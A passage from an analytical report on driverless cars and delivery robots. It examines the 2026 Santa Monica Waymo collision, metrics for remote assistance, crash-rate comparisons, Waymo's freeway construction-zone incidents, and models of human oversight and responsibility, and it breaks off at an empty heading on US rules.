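*External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) summarises evidence that external displays help most when a car is moving slowly or its intention is hard to see. The most sensible design is therefore a car that brakes early and then uses a light to confirm that it is yielding. Tests on ordinary streets would show whether the light helps enough to justify the risk of misleading people, but most outdoor tests have used more limited settings. *The Effectiveness of eHMI Displays on Pedestrian–Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Mixed-Traffic Environments*, for example, reports a test on a university street using a shuttle with a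 top speed of 15 mph.

### The collision in Santa Monica

All of this assumes that the pedestrian and the car can detect each other in time. They could not on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the collision.

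At about 8:30 a.m., the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, moved between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front, and quickly started across the road. The car, travelling at 17 mph under its automated driving system, braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. It stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

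The remote agent called 911 and directed the car to the kerb after the impact. Remote assistance could not have prevented the collision, though it was useful afterwards. If the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, as Waymo says, hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would have taken about 0.7 seconds, whereas an exchange with an agent takes several. The girl had already walked to the kerb, so moving the car did not risk dragging her, as happened when a Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath.

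Waymo argues that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at a higher speed. That may be right, because the software can start braking sooner than a person. But the comparison begins when the girl comes into view and assumes that the human driver was going as fast as the Waymo car. A careful driver passing a line of parents' cars outside a school might already have slowed down.

On Waymo's figures, the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been travelling at less than about 15.9 mph instead of 17 mph. The same braking over the same distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, which here was at least 17² − 6² = 253, and √253 is about 15.9. This calculation relies on the company's figure for the impact speed and assumes that the girl and the car would have met at the same place. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but it had been 15 mph until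 about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

### Passengers as untrained participants

Passengers choose to use a robotaxi, but they get no more training than pedestrians do. A taxi driver deals with many small problems that nobody thinks of as part of driving. A passenger can ask the driver to stop at the next corner, and the driver can see when the passenger has left a door open or needs help with a wheelchair.

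Even meeting the car can be difficult. Riders in the Chinese study compared the fixed pickup points to "invisible bus stops", because a car would drive past anyone waiting elsewhere. Tandon and colleagues note that a car may find a kerb ramp for a wheelchair user but fail to detect that construction equipment is blocking it. They want passengers to be able to ask for a different stopping place, and they suggest using sound or vibration to help people with visual impairments find the car. The car should not automatically obey a request to stop, because a frightened passenger may ask to get out in the middle of a fast road.

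Doors cause problems at the end of the trip. Waymo's Safe Exit feature is meant to help prevent passengers from opening a door into a cyclist's path. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026), passengers also leave doors open, so companies have to pay nearby gig workers to close them.

Some passengers fall asleep. In Los Angeles, firefighters woke one Waymo rider almost an hour after his six-minute trip had ended. A remote assistant had repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers before calling 911. A taxi driver could have shaken him awake, but a remote assistant has only speakers and interior cameras, and company rules often require a 911 call if the passenger doesn't respond.

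Austin recorded 99 of these calls in Waymo's first nine months there. If the remote assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Crews take the passenger to hospital in only about 3% of the calls. Austin officials said that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, but San Francisco officials did not disclose a number.

Calling 911 is still the right decision when a passenger may not be breathing, since a few minutes can determine whether they survive. The company could reduce the number of uncertain cases with a sensor that reliably detects breathing. If the passenger was breathing, dispatchers could send a less urgent response, or the company could send its own staff to wake them. But the company would also be monitoring everyone in the car more closely, including people who are well.

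Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, argues that companies have less incentive to solve such problems when someone else takes responsibility for them. He describes local governments as "massively subsidizing" automated driving. Charging companies for each unnecessary call would give them a reason to act. The charge should not apply when the assistant had good reason to fear a medical emergency, because staff might otherwise hesitate to call.

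Some passengers have real emergencies, and at least two have given birth in Waymo cars. During one of the births, in San Francisco in December 2025, the car detected unusual activity, and a remote assistant checked on the passenger and called 911. Passengers can also contact support staff themselves, using an emergency button above the seat in a Zoox or the tablet in a Waymo. Tom Dwiggins, fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, wants companies to agree on one standard way to immobilise a car, open its doors and contact its staff, because his crews have about four minutes on the way to a call and no time to look up each model.

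Strangers who want to harass a passenger can trap a driverless car by standing in front of and behind it. A human driver could edge forward, sound the horn or reverse away, and would at least be a witness. A remote agent can speak through the car and call the police, but should be wary of making it push through people. The agent may not be able to tell a threat from a pedestrian who has stopped to look at a phone. Keeping the doors locked and getting help quickly are therefore more dependable than driving off.

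### Delivery robots on the pavement

Small delivery robots bring the same problems onto the pavement, where there are no lanes and people constantly adjust their paths. *Walking with Robots* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people did "accommodation work", clearing space for robots and walking around them. Robots that companies may describe as fully autonomous often get through because people move out of their way.

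Passers-by sometimes go further and help a robot. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), researchers operated a robot that appeared unsure what to do, and passers-by stepped in 29 times in 15.5 hours. At the first site, a campus pavement with 7.3 people passing per minute, 14 people helped in 6.5 hours, or about 1 in 200. On a path with 28.2 people per minute, 10 people helped in 5.5 hours, or about 1 in 930. The comparison is rough because the researchers changed the robot's design between sessions, but a company can't count on any particular passer-by to help its robot.

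A stopped robot also leaves people unsure whether it is giving way or stuck. Researchers first described this "halting problem" for self-driving cars. On a pavement, a pedestrian and a robot may each wait for the other to move. A recorded voice can help, and *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), based on two weeks of fieldwork in Seoul, gives an example in its title. The wording is polite, but it is still a request for the pedestrian to make room. The same fieldwork found that the robots were affected by sewer covers and uneven pavements as well as by people.

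Moving aside is harder for some people than for others. If a robot 0.6 metres wide stops in the middle of a pavement 1.5 metres wide, it leaves 0.45 metres on each side, too little for a wheelchair 0.7 metres wide. The wheelchair could pass if the robot stopped against one edge, leaving 0.9 metres. Most people could step into the road to get around the robot, but a wheelchair user may have to go back to the last kerb ramp. A blind pedestrian may not know the robot is there until their cane or leg touches it. A light on top of the robot won't help them, but a spoken warning would if it came early enough and made clear where the robot was.

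Road crossings are the most dangerous part of a pavement robot's trip. At a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, a robot takes 8 seconds to cross a 12-metre-wide road. A car travelling at 30 mph covers about 107 metres in that time. A remote worker who approves the crossing, or drives the robot across, must therefore see traffic more than 100 metres away in both directions through cameras mounted close to the ground. A parked van could block that view. Network delay matters less, because the robot moves only 0.45 metres in 300 milliseconds.

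If a robot loses its connection halfway across a road, it should be able to reach the nearer kerb by itself, as long as the way is clear. Stopping in the road is usually the wrong response. In Hollywood in 2025, a robot blocked a fire engine when it paused while crossing the road. Tandon and colleagues attribute this to failures of both perception and planning. Even a robot too small to injure a driver can delay an emergency crew if it stops where it has no room to move aside.

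Local rules classify these robots differently. By March 2021 Pennsylvania law counted delivery robots as pedestrians, according to the title of a Car and Driver article cited in the Seoul study. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes robots operating under a regulatory sandbox, a temporary exemption that lets companies test technology that ordinary rules would restrict. The paper also reports interviews with field operators, the staff who work with the robots on the street.

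Classifying a robot as a pedestrian gives it a legal place to travel, but pedestrian rules are written for people who can hear a siren, step aside for a wheelchair and understand a firefighter's shouted instructions. Cities that allow robots on the pavement could instead set a minimum clear width that a robot must leave when it stops, and a time limit for the company to move it.

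## Measuring how much the humans do and whether it helps

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles, per mile or per trip, and how often this help changes the vehicle's driving plan. None gave a figure. His office listed this as the first finding in its report, and argued that cars that often need human guidance are less autonomous than their makers claim.

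### The reasons for refusing

In its letter to Markey, Waymo called the request rate a trade secret that would show competitors how quickly its engineering is progressing. May Mobility also claimed confidentiality, and added that companies have no standard way to measure these sessions, so the numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading". Nuro warned that detailed answers could create security weaknesses. Tesla skipped the question and cited trade secrets for what it left out. Interiano, writing for Aurora, said only that the frequency "varies" and offered a private briefing. Motional and Zoox did not give a rate or a specific reason for withholding it.

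The trade-secret argument has some merit, because a rival that knew Waymo's monthly request rate in every city could estimate where Waymo's software still performs poorly. But a yearly national average would reveal much less, and a regulator could receive the details in confidence. Waymo is also inconsistent, because its letter lists operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential but gives the number of agents on duty and the fleet size, which anyone can use to calculate the ratio. Nuro's security argument is weaker still, because knowing the requests per mile would not help an attacker break into the network.

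A better objection is that request rates may not be comparable between companies. Waymo's cars sometimes request help even when the ADS could confidently proceed, while another company's cars might request it only when they are stuck. Waymo would then report more requests, though its cars might be safer. This is a good reason not to rank companies by request rate, but each company could still publish its own rate every year, along with its definition of a request.

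Markey's office also expects too much of the rate at which cars request help. Cars don't send requests about mistakes their software fails to detect, so a low rate can mean that the software is overconfident. The rate is useful only alongside evidence of how good the humans' answers are.

### What the published figures leave out

Waymo said its software resolves the "vast majority" of its cars' requests before a human agent answers, but it gave no percentage. If the cars sent 100,000 requests a day and the software resolved 90% of them, agents would still answer 10,000. Those would probably include many of the hardest requests, since the software had more trouble with them.

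Motional's drop in questions about unusual obstacles, from about 90% to 6% of its remote interactions, is also hard to interpret because the percentages don't show how often interactions happened. Suppose there were 100 interactions per 1,000 miles in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other 10 stayed the same, obstacle interactions would have fallen to about 0.6 and the total to about 11. If the 90 obstacle interactions stayed the same, the others would have risen from 10 to 1,410. Both cases fit the percentages, though the second is far-fetched, especially as Motional credits better lane changes for the improvement.

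Neither figure shows how often the agents were right.

### Measures that would answer the question

A company could describe its remote assistance fairly well with seven measures.

| Measure | How to count it | What it misses on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per 1,000 miles | Every question a vehicle sends, including those it later resolves itself | Whether the vehicle asks when it should |
| Share that change the plan | Answers after which the vehicle does something different from what it had planned | Whether the change was an improvement |
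| Wrong-answer rate | Answers that a reviewer finds wrong, for each type of question | How much harm each mistake could cause |
| Advice the ADS rejects | Rejected share of good advice and of bad advice, separately | How often agents give bad advice |
| Response time | Median and 99th percentile, from the request to the answer's arrival | Whether the answer was right |
| Blocked road | Minutes that vehicles needing help stand in a lane or junction | How many people they delay |
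| Recovery time | Time from the stop until the vehicle drives off or a crew removes it | Whether the vehicle was in anyone's way |

The wrong-answer rate needs to be broken down by type of question, because a large number of easy questions can hide a high error rate on hard ones. Suppose agents answer 10,000 questions a day and get 0.1% wrong, which is 10 wrong answers a day. If 9,000 of the questions are about whether a cabin is empty or clean, and agents answer those correctly, all 10 mistakes are among the 1,000 questions about the road. The error rate on road questions is then 1%, ten times the overall rate.

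Reports of response times should include the 99th percentile, the time that only the slowest 1% of responses exceed. If staff answer 10,000 requests for help a day, 100 cars wait longer than that. The median could be five seconds while each of those 100 cars blocks a junction for several minutes. Waymo has published only an average of "a matter of seconds".

The companies promise that the ADS will ignore dangerous instructions, which can be tested directly by measuring how often it rejects bad advice. If agents give 10 pieces of bad advice and the ADS rejects eight, the car follows the other two. The ADS should also accept nearly all good advice, because a car that rejects everything avoids bad advice but gains nothing from having an agent. Waymo tests whether the ADS refuses unsafe paths but has not published the results.

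Companies already have much of the necessary data. Waymo and Motional measure speed and accuracy, Tesla audits randomly chosen help requests, and May Mobility searches a database of interactions for ones that its agents could have handled better. Companies would mainly still need to agree on definitions and have someone outside the company check the grading.

### How many answers a reviewer has to check

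To judge an answer, a reviewer needs the recording of what the agent saw and what happened afterwards. The reviewer should not see the agent's answer first, because it may influence their own.

Suppose a company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its agents make fewer than one mistake in 1,000 answers. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of finding no mistakes in *n* independent answers would be 0.999ⁿ. This has to be no more than 5%:

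n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The company therefore needs about 3,000 answers without an error. If reviewers find one, the sample has to grow to about 4,700. Even agents with a true error rate of one in 2,000 would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 answers without a mistake.

In the invented example, three thousand answers are less than a third of a day's work, but they must be independent. If they all came from one evening and most concerned the same power failure, one misunderstanding could affect hundreds of them. A random sample spread over several months, many agents and every city would be much better evidence.

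Reviewers need longer to collect enough examples of rare questions. If only 20 of the 10,000 daily questions concerned school buses, collecting 3,000 of them would take 150 school days. A company could speed this up by showing agents recorded scenes, which Waymo already does in training. Agents who know they are being tested may concentrate harder, so the company would have to mix the recordings into ordinary work without putting waiting cars at risk.

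At 10,000 answers a day, even a successful test would allow for almost 10 wrong ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on the questions and on how many of the wrong answers the ADS catches.

### What an audit can establish

In 2025, the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme and its process for building a safety case, the formal argument that a system is safe enough to use. Waymo (2025) reported that the audits took several months. For remote assistance, the auditors examined how Waymo trains its agents and carries out its procedures, and spent several days watching the work at a site.

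Auditors confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's 2023 best practice, which includes guidance on training and on responding to a vehicle's request. They also checked that the agents' work counted as assistance and not driving. The audit covered cybersecurity as well.

That is useful evidence of conformity, meaning that a company does what a standard requires. An outsider has checked that the training exists and that staff follow the procedures, and the site visit makes it harder to pass with good paperwork alone. But conformity doesn't guarantee good performance, because an agent can complete every required course and still misread a flashing light. Waymo's announcement contains no error rates, response times or rejection rates.

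Waymo announced the audit result in November 2025. The next month, its agents fell behind during the San Francisco power outage, and in January an agent gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. Neither event proves that the auditors made a mistake, since a programme can conform to a best practice without having enough staff for a city-wide emergency.

Waymo also cites the audit to answer the question of whether its cars are really autonomous if people sometimes help them. The audit supports the claim that the agents' work fits the industry's definition of assistance, but it can't show how much the cars depend on that work.

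To measure performance, an auditor could draw its own random sample from Waymo's logs, grade the answers independently and publish the error rates. It could also simulate a surge of requests and measure how long the answers take.

### What the crash comparisons show

The largest set of performance data is on crashes. Waymo publishes a comparison covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates below are crashes per million miles.

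| Outcome | Waymo | Human baseline | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Waymo shows 95% intervals on its charts, but the intervals in the table are approximations based on its published reductions and treat the human rate as exact. The interval for serious-injury crashes is the widest because Waymo's cars were in only about three, when about 58 would be expected at the human rate. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

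The human baseline comes from police reports and mileage data for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For the injury comparison, it also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74% instead of 82%.

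The method comes from peer-reviewed papers, most recently one by Kusano and colleagues in 2025 that covered 56.7 million miles. Later updates apply the same method to miles those reviewers did not examine, but Waymo publishes the data so that others can check the calculations.

Insurance claims provide another way to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Waymo cites *Comparative safety performance of autonomous- and human drivers*, a peer-reviewed 2024 paper by Di Lillo and colleagues, which the insurer Swiss Re led. It found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no bodily-injury claims. As in the sampling example, zero claims over that distance is still consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.8 per million miles. A follow-up over 25 million miles, which Waymo describes as under peer review, found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than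 for human drivers overall. The reduction was still 90% when compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made the most independent of these comparisons. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had over about 222 billion miles in the same places and years. Random variation in crash counts alone gives an interval of roughly 59% to 75% for that reduction. Waymo's rate was 71% lower than the human rate in Los Angeles but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

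*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full study, is a preprint that has been submitted to a journal. Companies have to report minor incidents that most drivers would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the federal reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They reduced 1,692 records from all companies to 736 crashes and judged 22% of those to be police-reportable, or possibly so. They accepted a judgment when two of the three researchers agreed and discussed the rest. Other readers might judge the reports differently, and the interval doesn't account for that.

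IIHS's estimate is lower than Waymo's, but it includes police-reportable crashes without injuries and covers crashes only through the end of 2024. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction, close to Waymo's figure. So there is strong evidence that Waymo's driverless service has fewer injury crashes than human drivers on these streets. That evidence doesn't extend to freeways, which both comparisons leave out, or to other companies, which don't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

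### Separating the people from the software

All these crash rates measure the car and its human support together. If a Waymo car avoids a crash because an agent interpreted a road closure correctly, it counts the same as if the car had avoided the crash alone. Waymo says remote assistance is part of why it has been able to expand safely.

The table's injury rate corresponds to about 182 crashes, but this total doesn't show whether remote assistance helped. If agents prevented 100 more crashes than they caused, there would have been about 282 without them. If they caused 10 more than they prevented, there would have been about 172. Crash rates also exclude mistakes that don't cause a collision, such as the wrong answer in Austin.

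Nobody outside Waymo can compare its crash rates with and without a safety operator on board, because the company publishes mileage only for driverless operation. IIHS identified 89 police-reportable Waymo crashes, 25 of which happened under supervision. Even with the supervised mileage, comparing the rates would not be a fair test of what the operator adds if supervised cars were testing newer software or driving on harder roads.

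Federal crash reports record whether a vehicle had a remote operator, but Teoh and colleagues point out that this field doesn't separate remote driving from remote assistance. Crashes with a remote operator or assistant recorded were about twice as likely to be police-reportable as those without, but this comparison reflects differences between two companies and how they filled in the form, so it doesn't show that remote staff make crashes worse. Every crash in the first group involved Cruise, and every crash recorded as having no operator involved Waymo, which also uses remote staff.

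A better method would compare each answer with what the ADS would have done alone. Motional's vehicles already send agents a proposed plan, so a reviewer could judge both the plan and the reply. Suppose the results for 10,000 answers looked like this:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ADS right | 9,895 | 5 |
| ADS wrong | 95 | 5 |

The ADS alone would make 100 mistakes. If it always followed the agents, it would make 10, because they would correct 95 of its mistakes and introduce 5 new ones. The Austin answer would count as one of the new mistakes, since the car had correctly stopped before it requested help. Reviewers would also have to count delays, because a car without an agent might avoid a mistake by blocking the road until the situation cleared.

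As the software improves, following the agents' answers can start to add mistakes. If the ADS made only five mistakes in 10,000 while the agents still made 10, following every answer would double the number of mistakes. A company should therefore repeat the comparison for each type of question after major software changes, and stop asking agents the questions that its software answers more reliably than they do.

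## Who must answer for a system that runs with little human involvement

In October and November 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes 11 times without causing a collision or an injury. The company's remote assistants could do little because a car that classifies a closed lane as open does not send them a request for help. The incidents are therefore a good case for comparing ways to oversee driverless vehicles, and for considering who should be held responsible when oversight fails.

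### Two rounds of freeway incidents

Waymo had already recalled its cars for a similar problem in June. The recall filing published by NHTSA describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving after both sets of incidents, and did so the day after those in May.

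CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a Waymo ride in May. The passenger, Elliot Slade, saw construction signs, lights and police, and said the car then sped up. Police chased it until it left the freeway.

Waymo's June remedy made the software better at recognising construction zones, ranked them above other hazards, and slowed the car when the software detected that it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars already in a zone. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

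The problem came back in the autumn, and after eight more incidents Waymo changed its cars' operational design domain on 6 November to reduce their exposure to freeway closures, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three days later, three more cars drove through stretches closed off with cones.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) based its freeway ban on two events. Three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates both events to 5 and 6 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) places them in the following week. The three Burlingame cars may therefore be the three that Waymo counted on 9 November.

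The order took effect on 11 November and became public six days later. It bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, for both testing and rides, but lets them continue on city streets. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV will consider lifting the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. The department noted that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrections.

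Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, and on 19 November it filed recall 26E086. The Straits Times reported that the company was still working on a remedy.

Potter reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but that description is hard to accept after 24 of them in seven months. The company also cites its 95% reduction in serious crashes, but that comparison leaves out freeways.

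### What each arrangement could have caught

An oversight arrangement is the combination of human roles, company procedures and legal powers meant to catch and correct a system's failures. The table compares how four arrangements would deal with a car that enters a closed lane.

| Arrangement | How a person learns of the problem | Result in a closed lane | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant watching | By seeing it | Could stop the car before or soon after it enters | Attention fades, and each car needs a watcher |
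| Help on request | The vehicle asks | No help unless the software registers a difficulty | The software being checked decides when to call for a check |
| Independent alarm | A separate system finds a conflict between the car's path and other evidence | Could warn of the closure in advance | False alarms and unlisted roadworks |
| Review of fleet data | Reports and recordings reveal a pattern | Can prevent repeats | Does not protect people at the first incidents |

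**Constant watching** is the most direct solution. For a 12-foot lane at 65 mph, the US manual on traffic control devices sets the length of the diagonal line of cones that closes the lane at 780 feet (238 metres), which a car covers in about 8 seconds. An attentive watcher could act in that time. But the seven cars in May drove between cones from the next lane, which would have given a watcher much less warning.

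The watcher also needs a way to stop or redirect the car, and Waymo's remote assistants cannot brake it. Staffing would be a bigger obstacle. If about 1,600 cars are driving at a typical moment, as Waymo's February mileage suggests, watching each one around the clock would take about 6,700 people working 40 hours a week. Watching only the cars that approach known freeway roadworks would take far fewer people, but they would still face the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described.

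**Help on request** depends on two things:

share of errors caught = share for which the vehicle asks × share of those answered correctly

Suppose cars send a help request in 20% of the cases where they are about to enter a closed lane, and agents answer 99% of these requests correctly. This catches 19.8% of the errors. Perfect agents would raise that only to 20%, but sending requests in 40% of cases would raise it to 39.6%. Better training for agents therefore does almost nothing about errors that the software doesn't detect.

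A car that detects the cones may still enter the lane without requesting remote help if its software gives too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which is one of the two causes given in the June filing. The extra remote assistance in the June remedy could help a car leave a construction zone, but only after it has driven in among the workers.

**An independent alarm** can go off even if the driving software has not detected a problem. It could compare each car's route with the highway agency's list of planned closures, or flag a car driving where no other traffic goes. It must use different evidence from the driving software, because if both rely on the same cone detector, they will miss the same cones.

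False alarms limit how useful an alarm can be. Suppose Waymo's cars made 20,000 freeway trips a day, and an alarm caught 90% of closed-lane entries but also went off by mistake on 0.1% of trips. Over the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, it would have caught about 10 of the 11 entries and produced 800 false alarms. Staff would handle only about 20 alarms a day, but just one in 81 would be real, so they might start to dismiss them. Bainbridge also asked who would notice if the alarm system stopped working.

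The alarm should therefore slow the car automatically while a person checks. At 65 mph, a car travels about 290 metres in 10 seconds, so someone who first has to open a video feed may respond too late. The June remedy was a step in this direction because it included operational changes to better identify planned construction zones. But a list of planned closures won't include emergency repairs or a traffic break that officers have just started. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that several officers had to block the Waymo car with their own vehicles during the traffic break on Interstate 280, and that the highway patrol had no communication with the company about it.

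**Review of fleet data** is the only one of the four arrangements known to have stopped the incidents, though it took several attempts. In the autumn, Waymo's cars had eight incidents over 37 days before the company changed where they could drive, which did not prevent the three on 9 November. The DMV issued its order two days later.

A limit agreed in advance would have suspended freeway driving sooner. If the eight incidents were evenly spaced, a rule that suspended it after the third would have taken effect after about two weeks and prevented the other five. Waymo's managers also wouldn't have had to decide whether each new incident was serious enough to justify a suspension.

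A regulator is useful here because, unlike the company, it doesn't lose fares when cars are kept off freeways. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Koopman telling The New York Times that airport trips, which depend heavily on freeways, are "a huge fraction of the value" Waymo can unlock. But a regulator can act only on what it knows. Police officers saw the Interstate 280 incident, and millions of people watched the video. A car that passes through an empty work zone at 3 a.m. may leave no trace outside the company's logs, and a company may not volunteer the worst of what it knows, as Cruise showed in 2023.

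For closed lanes, the best arrangement would therefore combine an independent alarm that slows the car with an agreed incident limit that a regulator can enforce. Constant watching makes most sense for a short period after a company starts driving on a new kind of road. Help on request should remain for unclear scenes, where the software is more likely to detect that it needs help.

### What it means for a person to be in control

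*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, argues that a car can be under human control even when nobody is watching it. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from debates about autonomous weapons, where many people wanted to keep humans in control but disagreed about what that involved. The paper proposes two conditions for such control.

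Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. For example, people close a lane to protect the workers in it. A car meets the condition if it avoids the lane for that reason, or because its designers gave the workers' safety the right priority, but not if it enters the lane to avoid a lesser hazard.

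Their *tracing* condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or operation. This person must understand what the system can do and accept that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects. They need not be operating the machine when something goes wrong.

On this account, a driverless car can be under meaningful human control without anyone watching it, and an emergency button may not give a person such control if the car gives them no reason to press it. This is a better test than whether a human is "in the loop". It also makes Waymo's Safety Board a more suitable candidate for responsibility. The board reviewed the spring incidents, asked for more information on 1 June and decided on the recall a week later. Its members could understand the pattern and withdraw the cars, which no remote assistant could do.

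However, the conditions are hard to apply as a legal standard. Every driver, human or automated, sometimes fails to respond to a good reason, and the theory does not specify how many failures amount to a loss of control. Tracing can also be difficult in a large company, where one person understands the software, another sets the launch date and a third sees the incident reports. Naming a responsible executive solves this only if that executive receives the information and can delay the launch.

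### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how, when responsibility for an automated system is unclear, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over what the system did. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which crushes in a collision to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

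One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control-room light led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly with unreliable speed readings. People made serious mistakes in both accidents, but the systems' design had made those mistakes more likely.

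The Tempe crash fits the same pattern, since Uber's safety operator is the only person convicted of a crime over it. Elish's argument doesn't excuse the operator's inattention, but it shows why, given Uber's own failures, the operator's conviction doesn't fully settle who was responsible.

The freeway incidents differ because no individual worker was involved closely enough in the decision to be blamed. No operator had a wheel or pedals, and the June filing attributes the earlier incidents to the software. Responsibility therefore went to the company. A law that assigned a remote supervisor to every 50 cars would provide an individual to blame, but it would not make road workers safer if the supervisor received no warning before a car entered a closed lane.

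### Requiring a human without evidence

Ben Green made a broader case against such laws in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms used in government decisions, such as those about bail or welfare. He found that the policies mostly assumed people could do this well, although research suggests they often can't. People may defer to a bad recommendation or override a good one for bad reasons.

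Green argued that these policies can also do harm. A human overseer makes a faulty system look acceptable, so an agency may adopt one it would otherwise have rejected and later blame the overseer for the system's mistakes. Green proposed that an agency first justify using the system at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public be able to review this justification before the agency goes ahead.

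Green's argument is even stronger for driverless cars. A government algorithm usually gives an official a recommendation, and even an official who is inclined to trust the computer at least sees it. A driverless car makes nearly all its decisions without showing them to anyone, so a remote assistant has no chance to correct them. Throughout the autumn, Waymo could have satisfied a law that merely required remote assistants while its cars kept entering closed lanes.

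Green's demand for evidence can go too far if regulators treat missing evidence as a reason to remove people. A company should have to prove both that its cars work safely without remote staff, if it wants to run them that way, and that its remote staff make the cars safe, if it claims they do.

### When a person is worth keeping

People remain useful because they fail in different ways from software. In the Cruise crash, remote staff reportedly saw a woman on the car's bonnet while the software registered a side impact. People can also reassure a passenger, explain a problem to a firefighter and understand a road closure that isn't on the map. Someone must also be able to decide to stop a service, which is a judgment about acceptable risk as well as a technical one.

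To prevent a particular error, the person needs four things.

- **Information:** They must learn of the problem from something other than the software that caused it.
- **Time:** They must be able to understand the scene and act before harm occurs.
- **Competence:** They need training for that kind of problem, and practice in recognising it.
- **Authority:** The vehicle or the company must act on their decision, and nobody should punish them for a cautious one.

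All four must be present at once. If each were present 90% of the time, independently of the others, the person could prevent only about 66% of errors (0.9⁴). A remote assistant in the freeway incidents would usually have lacked the first, and so could not have used the others. The agent in the Austin school bus case had authority over the outcome, perhaps more than the evidence on the screen justified.

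These conditions are much easier to meet when people oversee a whole fleet. A safety board can study recordings for days, call in engineers and suspend a service without having to react in seconds. Its work is slower and prevents only later incidents, but it suits human abilities better than watching an empty road.

### Who is responsible under current rules

Laws differ in whether they regulate the vehicle, the person who supervises it or the company. The table lists the main duties, some of which have not yet taken effect.

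| Rules | Who is responsible | What a human must be able to do | What the company reports | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Manufacturer, and operator for crash reports | No general requirement for remote staff | Crashes and safety defects | NHTSA can order a recall but doesn't license services |
| California | Permit holder | Communicate with the vehicle, passengers and emergency workers | Crashes and other operating data | DMV, and the Public Utilities Commission for paid rides |
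| United Kingdom | Authorised entity for the driving, licensed operator for overseeing the trip | Detect and respond to problems during a trip | Safety information that regulators require | The authorities that grant authorisations and licences |
| Germany | Vehicle's owner, with a technical supervisor | Approve manoeuvres, deactivate the vehicle, contact passengers | Stored driving data, on request | Federal motor transport authority and state authorities |
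| UN draft | Manufacturer | Depends on the vehicle's design | Safety problems found in service | National approval authority |
| China | Company operating the service, with local variations | Supervise remotely and respond to problems | Accidents and operating data | City and transport authorities |

### The United States

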